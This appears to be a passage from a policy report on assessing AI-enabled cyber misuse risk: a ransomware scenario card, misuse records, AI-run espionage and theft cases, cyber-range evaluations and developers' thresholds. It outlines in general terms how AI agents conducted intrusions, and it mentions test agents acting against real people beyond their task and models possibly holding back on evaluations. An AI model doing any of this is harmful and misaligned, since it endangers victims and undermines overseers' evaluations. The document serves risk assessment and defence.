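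The analyst should state what kind of help the model gives. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish greater capability, greater throughput and entirely new kinds of attack. Greater capability mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, while greater throughput raises the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because a model may attract new criminals as well as speed up existing ones.

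### The scenario card for the ransomware case

A developer can describe the whole scenario on one page and give it to evaluators before they design any tests. The details and figures in this card are invented.

| Entry | Ransomware scenario |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Extortion of a mid-sized manufacturing firm with ransomware |
| Why it is foreseeable | Criminals already do it, the motive is money, and this group lacks one main skill |
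| Threat actor | Three people, one of whom can program, with a few thousand euros, two months and no ties to a larger gang |
| Target | A firm with few security staff and a factory that stops when its computers do |
| Steps | Choose a firm; get into its network; gain enough control to lock its files; negotiate and collect |
| Baseline | The same people with search engines, criminal forums and other available models; 1.8 percent chance of success |
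| Bottleneck | Gaining control of the network; 10 percent chance of success |
| Model's contribution | Guidance whenever the group gets stuck inside the network; also a faster search for targets |
| Harm per success | The ransom and two weeks of lost production |
| Related cases | Hundreds of similar groups; the same group against a hospital |
| Question for evaluators | How far does the model raise the 10 percent chance at the bottleneck? |
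| Most doubtful assumption | The group does not buy ready-made access to a network from other criminals |
| When to revise | A more capable model, a new incident, or a change in what criminals can buy |

The doubtful assumption deserves its own line because the scenario could fail if that assumption is wrong. If the group could cheaply buy access to a network someone else had already broken into, the model's guidance would matter less, and the developer would be testing the wrong step.

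The related cases are on the card because a single extortion is too small to be a systemic risk in the EU.

A card also makes it easier to see why two evaluations disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a small-company ransomware scenario in which an OC3 actor, a group of about ten experienced professionals, extorts the victim in two ways, typically by locking its data and threatening to publish it. The scenario's baseline assumes no significant use of AI, whereas the amateurs can already use other models. The same model will appear to help more with the same task when it is compared with a baseline without AI.

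The developer can publish most of the card and keep the detailed steps confidential. Outside experts could then object that three amateurs would give up after a week, or that their chance of gaining control is closer to 1 percent than 10 percent. Settling such objections requires evidence of what similar groups have tried and how often they failed.

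## What records of past misuse can and cannot show

Records of past misuse come mainly from AI developers, public databases of AI incidents, and the police forces and hotlines that take crime reports. Nobody designed these records to estimate how often, or how much, an AI model helps a criminal. Some count banned accounts, while others count news stories or complaints from victims, so adding their totals would be meaningless.

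### What each source counts

Developers publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, fraud and the surveillance of dissidents. Such reports can be very detailed because developers can often see what a user asked the model to do, which police rarely can. But Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are better evidence of what the most ambitious users attempt than of what most misusers do.

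OpenAI has published similar reports since early 2024. The February edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), consists of case studies of scams and covert influence operations. Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, and they can observe attacks from the victims' side because they defend customers' computers and email. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a method of attacking people through hotel wifi. Two months later, Anthropic described the same method from the attackers' side, because a Russian espionage group had used its model Claude in the operation.

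Counts of misuse are rarer than case studies. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from the accounts Anthropic banned because there was enough detail to classify them, then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics. They found that 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

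Incident databases depend mostly on the news. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm submitted by the public. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the same entries by type of risk, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise news stories and label them as incidents or hazards.

The entries in the OECD's monitor vary so much that counting them reveals little about misuse. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (OECD, 2026) reports that AI enabled attacks in which thieves stole more than $600 million. *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (OECD, 2026) concerns a product that might lose its users money, and *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (OECD, 2026) is about AI that protects people from criminals. Anyone using the monitor to count misuse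 would have to read the entries and remove those that don't describe it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind did this kind of sorting by hand in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a study of about 200 cases from media reports. Most cases took little technical skill and involved easily available AI abilities, such as imitating a real person. The cases date from January 2023 to March 2024, before criminals had AI agents that could carry out long tasks, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

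Police figures on fraud record the harm but usually not the tools used to cause it. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to criminals in Cambodia who used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Their victims could tell the police how much they had lost, but probably not that a language model had written some of the messages.

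Hotlines for child sexual abuse material, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, try to identify AI-generated images. Their figures are hard to compare because one report may contain a single image or thousands, and several people may report the same image. A rise can mean that offenders are producing more, that online platforms are searching harder, or that analysts have become better at recognising synthetic images. Hotlines and journalists also notice public misuse, such as the sexualised images people made with xAI's chatbot Grok, sooner than they notice images an offender makes and keeps at home.

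### How a developer can use the records

These records can most easily show that a misuse happens, because one well-documented case is enough. Anthropic disrupted criminals who stole companies' data and demanded money not to publish it. They were suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, the criminals went from first access to bulk theft in only hours. Given this case, a developer can't reasonably dismiss the ransomware scenario as speculation. However, affiliates of an established group may have contacts and experience that the three amateurs lack, so the case is weak evidence that the amateurs would succeed.

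A baseline success rate is much harder to get because it requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and failed attempts leave few traces. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates its baselines from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, with one specialist checking each estimate. The estimates therefore depend partly on judgement, even in cybercrime, where records are comparatively good.

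A developer could easily misread the 6.5 percent figure from Guru and colleagues. The bottleneck in the ransomware case is gaining control of the victim's network, and moving between computers is a large part of that. The figure is the share of banned accounts that used Claude to move between computers. It could be low because few of the account holders ever got into a network, because they used other tools once inside, or because Anthropic missed those who used the model most carefully. It therefore cannot support or refute the scenario's assumption that the amateurs have a 10 percent chance of gaining control. Firms that investigate break-ins would have better evidence, since they can see where intruders got stuck, although victims seldom hire them after an attack that failed early.

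Cases from before 2023 are a reasonable guide to what criminals do without language models. Recent cases include criminals who already use several models, so they are more relevant if the baseline allows the group to use other models, as in the ransomware scenario. Mixing old and recent cases would produce a rate that fits neither baseline.

Records can also alert a developer that a scenario is out of date. Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires signatories to broaden or deepen their risk assessment, or repeat it in full, if serious incidents or monitoring results warrant it. A recital adds that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone realises it matters, so developers need to start tracking it before then.

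Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how fast misuse is growing, but it is a good reason to check whether a scenario written a year earlier still describes what criminals do with a model.

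### Why so much misuse is missing

Developers miss misuse that looks like ordinary work. Someone who asks a model to translate a friendly message may be a scammer or a tourist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals who used AI to make their existing methods more efficient, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models at different stages. Each developer may then see only a harmless-looking part of the operation. The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider of that service would have seen requests that appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

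Developers also decide what to publish about misuse of their own models. A company has reasons to play down embarrassing misuse, but also to publicise cases in which it caught a spy, because they make its monitoring look good and its models look powerful. Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. That was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Other explanations are possible, such as fewer users or misuse that was harder to spot, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the company's data.

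Threat reports rarely include the total number of users or requests, so readers can't calculate a rate. Suppose a developer bans 400 accounts for cyber misuse one year and 800 the next. If its number of users also doubled, the rate of detected misuse stayed the same. If it doubled the number of investigators instead, misuse may even have fallen.

Developers' records contain almost no misuse of open-weight models, because developers can't monitor these models after release. A closely monitored closed model can therefore have a long record of misuse while an open-weight model with similar abilities has almost none. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that people can also copy an open-weight model, train it further and remove its safety features. Companies that investigate attacks sometimes find traces of AI in malware, but would often struggle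 to tell which model wrote the code.

### Reported and estimated losses from cybercrime

Cybercrime is one of the few kinds of misuse for which researchers have compared reported losses with an estimate of the total. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 859,532 complaints for 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, roughly 30 times as much. The FBI figure covers only losses reported to the center, while the estimate is meant to cover all damage worldwide.

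| | FBI complaints, 2024 | Estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $16.6 billion | $500 billion a year; 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Territory | Mostly victims in the United States | The whole world |
| Costs counted | Mainly money that victims lost directly | Direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks, and defence spending |
| Method | Adds up what victims reported | Scales up surveys of British businesses and American individuals, then adds global spending on security |

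The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, so the difference in territory alone could explain a large part of the thirtyfold gap. Costs other than direct losses, including about $100 billion spent on defence, explain more of it. The gap therefore doesn't show that victims report only a thirtieth of their losses.

Under-reporting is still substantial. According to a former head of the FBI centre, only 10 to 12 percent of American victims filed complaints in 2016, although the basis for that estimate is unclear. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the FBI's figure by 3.8 to adjust for territory and by ten to adjust for unreported crime, which gave $631 billion in direct losses. If victims reported 90 percent of their losses, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in this method, partly because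 people who lose a lot may be more likely to complain, in which case multiplying by ten would be too much.

Lukosiute and colleagues' preferred estimate relies on surveys, which ask a large sample of people or businesses whether they were victims, rather than on complaints. It puts individuals' direct losses at about $200 billion a year. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, cites the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's much higher figure of $442 billion for scams alone in 2024–25. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and found that published figures for total damage range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. They warn that companies selling security products have an incentive to publish large numbers.

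This uncertainty makes it almost impossible to detect the effect of AI in the totals. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20 percent increase would add $100 billion, which some developers treat as severe enough to require stronger safeguards. An extra $1 billion would add only 0.2 percent. The 90 percent interval is $900 billion wide, so either increase could go unnoticed. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in staffing at fraud operations.

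Reported losses are still useful as a minimum. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's total as one and warn that a developer who set a threshold from reported losses alone would substantially understate the harm.

### When a developer detects nothing

Suppose a developer looks for groups that have used its model to carry out ransomware attacks and finds none. How many there could have been depends on the chance of detecting each one. If the developer would detect one case in ten, it would miss any given case 90 percent of the time. The chance of missing all of them is 0.9^n, where n is the number of real cases:

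| Real cases | Chance of detecting none |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35 percent |
| 20 | 12 percent |
| 28 | 5.2 percent |
| 29 | 4.7 percent |

Statisticians commonly rule out a number at 95 percent confidence if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of detecting each case of misuse, zero detections are therefore compatible with up to 28 real cases. Dividing three by the chance of detection gives a quick approximation, in this case 30. If the chance of detection is only 1 percent, zero detections are compatible with about 300 real cases.

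The difference matters under EU law because the ransomware risk may become systemic if the model helps hundreds of similar groups. A developer can be confident that there were not hundreds of cases if it detects one in ten, but not if it detects one in a hundred. For an open-weight model that nobody monitors, the chance of detection is close to zero, so the calculation gives no useful upper limit on the number of cases.

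A single detected case also leaves the true number uncertain. If one case in ten is detected, one detection suggests about ten real cases, but up to 45 would be consistent with it under the same 95 percent test.

All of this assumes that the developer knows its detection rate and that every case is equally easy to detect. A developer can estimate the rate by having staff imitate criminals and counting how many its monitoring catches. It can also compare its records with an independent list. If police identify 40 criminals who used the model and the developer had already caught four of them, its detection rate is roughly one in ten. That estimate is probably too high, since careless criminals are easier for both the police and the developer to find. The most skilled misusers are likely to be missing from both lists.

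### The espionage campaign of 2025

Even a well-documented case may not show whether AI made a difference. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

Guru and colleagues later described how the campaign worked. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to openly available security-testing tools. People set the overall direction and the model carried out most of the steps. It mapped the targets' systems, exploited a weakness in a public-facing server, collected login credentials and used them to move through the victim's internal systems. It also selected what to examine next without instructions and adapted when it encountered unexpected equipment. After it gathered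 tens of thousands of records, a person directed the final download.

AI was therefore central to the operation, but it is unclear what the attackers would have achieved without it. A group working for a state may well have skilled hackers who could have carried out the same steps more slowly. Claude also made mistakes, according to Anthropic's announcement, and sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work. The most plausible gain is in throughput, because a few people could pursue many targets at once. To confirm this, an analyst would need to know how many organisations the same people could have attacked in the same time by their usual methods.

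Guru and colleagues gave the group their highest possible risk score, 100, but the score doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened without the model. Up to 35 points depend on the actor's intent, skill and similar signals, up to 35 on the model's capacity to help and the interface used, and up to 30 on actual or potential impact. An attacker's skill can therefore raise the score, even though skilled attackers may need less help from the model.

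The campaign is more useful as a sign that scenarios need revising. The group used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, and dozens of medium-risk actors in the study used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to its use of the model to link those techniques into a continuous operation. In the scenario card for the ransomware case, the model gives the criminals guidance whenever they get stuck. After this campaign, a developer should also consider a version in which the model carries out the work itself.

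That version would be less relevant to three amateurs if only a state could build the software that directs the model. But Anthropic reports that publicly available programs now reproduce much of that software, and that every type of attacker it investigated has adopted the approach. These cases are good evidence that groups without state backing can use the approach, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because Anthropic's investigators chose striking ones.

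### The Binance theft of 2026

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than a third of all the losses in complaints to the FBI for 2024, so one theft of this size can distort a yearly total. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it.

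The day after the theft, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one expert's view that it signalled a wave of AI hacking. Three days later, Constantin (2026) published *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. The headline presents the use of AI as a fact, but the article says that this was the opinion of security experts and that nobody had confirmed it. Anyone compiling an incident database from headlines would have recorded the theft as an AI-enabled attack.

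Binance published its own account on 3 November. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered the infection and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they posed as a nonexistent company and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

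AI appears in the account on 20 October, when the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises withdrawals. They emptied five online wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the victim's AI was the new element and the other steps were conventional. "None of it required a model," he said of those steps. The hackers may still have used AI to research employees or write messages, even if they didn't need it. But nothing in Binance's account suggests that a general-purpose model supplied a skill the hackers lacked.

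It is less clear whether the internal tool made a difference. If the hackers used it only to find information they could have found by hand from the engineer's computer, the theft would probably have gone ahead without it. If the tool had permissions the engineer did not, it may have got them past the bottleneck. Either way, a test of how well a model helps an outsider break into a network would have missed this danger. Evaluators would need to test whether an intruder who controls one employee's computer can use the company's own AI against the company.

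In the ransomware scenario, too, if the manufacturing firm has given an AI assistant broad access to its network, three amateurs who get in might have a better than 10 percent chance of gaining control, even without the model the developer is assessing. The developer would then need to add the assistant to the description of the target and re-estimate the baseline before evaluators design their test.

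## Turning a scenario into tasks and thresholds

The scenario card for the ransomware case leaves evaluators to estimate how far the model raises the group's 10 percent chance of gaining control of the network. They build a proxy task that resembles the bottleneck, run the model on it several times, and compare its success rate with a capability threshold that the developer set beforehand. Most disputes are about whether the task resembles the harmful step closely enough for the score to be informative, and where the threshold should be.

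### Whether the task resembles the harmful step

A proxy task is valid if success on it is good evidence of success at the harmful step. An exercise on a simulated network may overstate the risk because the designers planted a weakness and nobody is watching for intruders, which makes it easier than a real intrusion. It may also understate the risk because the model has no internet access, no human partner and a few hours instead of two months. Many exercises are too easy in some respects and too hard in others, so evaluators can't correct the score by a fixed amount.

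Evaluators can check the task's validity by giving it to people. Professional penetration testers should mostly complete the network exercise, while amateurs like the three in the ransomware case should mostly fail. If both groups did equally well, the exercise would not be measuring the skill the amateurs lack. Evaluators can also ask investigators of real break-ins whether attackers get stuck in the same places.

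Evaluators should also choose a scoring rule that fits the scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI. An evaluator could report that as 30 percent success or 69 percent progress. Only finished attacks count if the criminals leave everything to the model, but partial progress matters as well if they can take over when it gets stuck.

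### Question sets, multi-step tasks and simulated networks

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, and LAB-Bench covers skills used in biology research, such as reading figures and correcting protocols. Evaluators can run either in an afternoon and get a similar score if they repeat it. But a correct answer shows only that the model has the knowledge, and a novice with good advice may still fail in the laboratory.

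On some question sets, the best models also score too close together to tell apart. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models all scored within five points of human experts' estimated score.

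In multi-step tasks, a model has to write and run code, look at the results and try again. Cybench takes its tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses flaws in real software that companies have paid people to report. These tasks are closer to real hacking, but each covers only a small part of an attack.

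Models have quickly saturated several cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models went from 27 percent on one capture-the-flag exercise with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that Mythos has since completed every Cybench task. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on another test, ExploitBench, but only 39 percent when OpenAI rebuilt it with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the rebuilt test still has room to measure improvement.

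Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, most closely resemble a whole attack because the model must link many steps across several machines. They are expensive to build and usually have no human defenders.

| | Question sets | Multi-step tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench | Cybench, BountyBench | The Last Ones, Zero Energy |
| Realism | Low; tests knowledge | Medium; tests a few skills at a time | High for the attack, low for the defence |
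| Cost | Low | Medium | Months to build; up to hundreds of dollars per run |
| Repeatability | High, until the answers leak into training data | High, until solutions leak | Lower; runs take different routes, and few are affordable |

The next table gives recent scores on cyber tests. The FrontierCyber results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the security firm that built the test's challenges from real systems and grouped them by predicted difficulty. The later results for The Last Ones come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

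| Test | Recent results | Does it still separate the best models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Mythos: every task | No |
| ExploitBench, original | GPT-6 Astra: 100 percent | No |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | GPT-6 Astra: 39 percent | Probably |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226; GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | Yes |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10; a later version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | Doubtful, since newer models have beaten a harder network |
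| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run | Only by time and cost |

Greater realism can also put outsiders at risk. AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring runs in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Evaluators now have a good reason to keep models offline, although this makes the test less like a real attack.

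### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The designers did not deliberately include a way in. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether models could "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path".

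AISI tested three OpenAI models by giving them a single objective, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the typical times and costs.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
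| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

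Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is far too large to be luck.

Both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is strong evidence that the models can work out an attack that nobody prepared for them, which older tests with planted weaknesses could not show.

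The result is much weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes the limits listed in AISI's technical report. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A model that would have set off alarms within an hour could therefore carry on for two days. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

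The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, without cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A larger network would give an attacker more to search but also more ways in, so it is unclear whether this made the test easier or harder.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. For the ransomware case, the error makes the result more relevant, because the amateurs' bottleneck comes after they get into the network.

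Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and AISI believes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

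AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. Switching off safeguards is normal for a capability evaluation, but it means the results don't show what a criminal with an ordinary account could do.

### What developers' thresholds require

Anterola and colleagues set out the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as they stood in July 2026:

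| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do or cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Ability |
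| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards even during development.

AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the requirement for devising new strategies from a general goal very well, though they fit the one for an end-to-end attack less well because the setup error gave the models a head start. But OpenAI had other evidence, and had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months earlier.

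Anthropic's previous policy described the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks as potentially serious but left the threshold undecided. Its February 2026 policy dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, and it withheld Mythos from general release because of them. A developer can therefore act responsibly without a threshold, but outsiders cannot predict when it will act or check whether it should have acted sooner.

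Meta and Amazon refer to the skill of the attacker whom the model would help. Naming who receives the help makes a human trial easier to design, but it makes a test like Zero Energy harder to apply, because the model in that test worked alone.

OpenAI has a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. Its highest cyber tier closely follows the Critical level. The middle tier resembles High but adds the condition that the model substantially helps "small organizations", which would plausibly cover three extortionists. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle tier compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to other chatbots that are just as dangerous.

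These texts may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Evaluators should record which version of a threshold they compared each result with.

### Why a model can cross one threshold and not another

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add beyond what would occur without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

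Suppose a model can automate an attack on a reasonably well-protected company and raises a group's chance of success from 2 to 12 percent. If 100 groups each use it once a year and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million, the model adds ten successful attacks and $20 million of damage a year. If 10,000 groups use it, it adds $2 billion. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so it would cross an ability threshold in both or in neither, but it would cross an outcome threshold of $1 billion a year only in the second.

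Ability thresholds are easier to test than outcome thresholds, because a developer can compare them with results from an exercise. They are also harder to manipulate, since the developer can't bring a model below the threshold by assuming that few criminals will use it. Outcome thresholds are closer to what the law is about, but they require estimates of how many people will try and how much harm each success would do. A developer could sensibly use an ability threshold to trigger a closer look, and an estimate of harm to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

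### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but can't prove that one is safe. Zhang reports that Krueger did not expect more investment to solve this problem soon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* seems to take the opposite view. It says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached the threshold.

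Krueger's point holds for hard tests and OpenAI's for easy ones. If an exercise is harder than the real step, a model that completes it could probably manage the real step too, but a model that fails might still manage it. If an exercise is easier than the real step and needs the same skill, failure suggests that the model can't manage the real step, but success is only weak evidence that it can. For example, a model that can't find its way around an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. Failure is evidence of inability only if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability and the model didn't recognise the test and hold back.

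Easy tests are losing their value because capable models now pass them. Once a model passes them all, its developer has to rely on hard tests, which can confirm a danger but not rule it out. Anthropic was in a similar position when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that ruling out the next threshold may soon be "difficult or impossible under the current regime".

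A developer then has to decide what to do with an inconclusive result. When OpenAI got one for Astra, it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model, so it tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have gone without those precautions for more than three weeks.

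This policy is cautious, but if developers can rarely rule a danger out, they will treat nearly every new model as dangerous, and the threshold will no longer help them tell models apart. Krueger's conclusion is also too broad for some purposes. Nobody can test whether a model is safe in general, but evaluators can sometimes show that it falls below a particular level on a particular task, which may be all that a well-written threshold requires.

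### Reporting the test so that others can judge it

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluators obtained it. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers disclose which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how they drew out the model's ability, how people performed on it, and how the result affected their conclusions. Most of these items apply equally well to cyber tests. For example, because AISI disclosed the router error in its report on Zero Energy, readers can tell that the result is more about moving within a network than breaking into one.

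BenchRisk assesses the tests themselves. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and found 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 countermeasures. They grouped the failures under comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their model to it. McGregor and colleagues give that failure a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, down from 0.8, so the benchmark earns 0.56 points. All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses under at least one heading.

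The scores depend on judgement. When five of the researchers separately assessed the same benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. BenchRisk also relies on public documents, so a careful test with poor documentation will score badly. BenchRisk is most useful as a checklist for people designing a test, and a high score doesn't show that the test is valid for a particular scenario.

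### Tasks and a threshold for the ransomware case

For the ransomware scenario, evaluators could simulate the network of a mid-sized manufacturer with ordinary protections. The model starts on one employee's computer, because breaking into the network is a separate step. It succeeds if it places a harmless marker file on the computers that run the factory, which stands in for locking them. A program imitates the firm's small security staff by checking alerts during working hours and disconnecting any computer that looks suspicious. The program is less realistic than a person, but it behaves the same way in every run.

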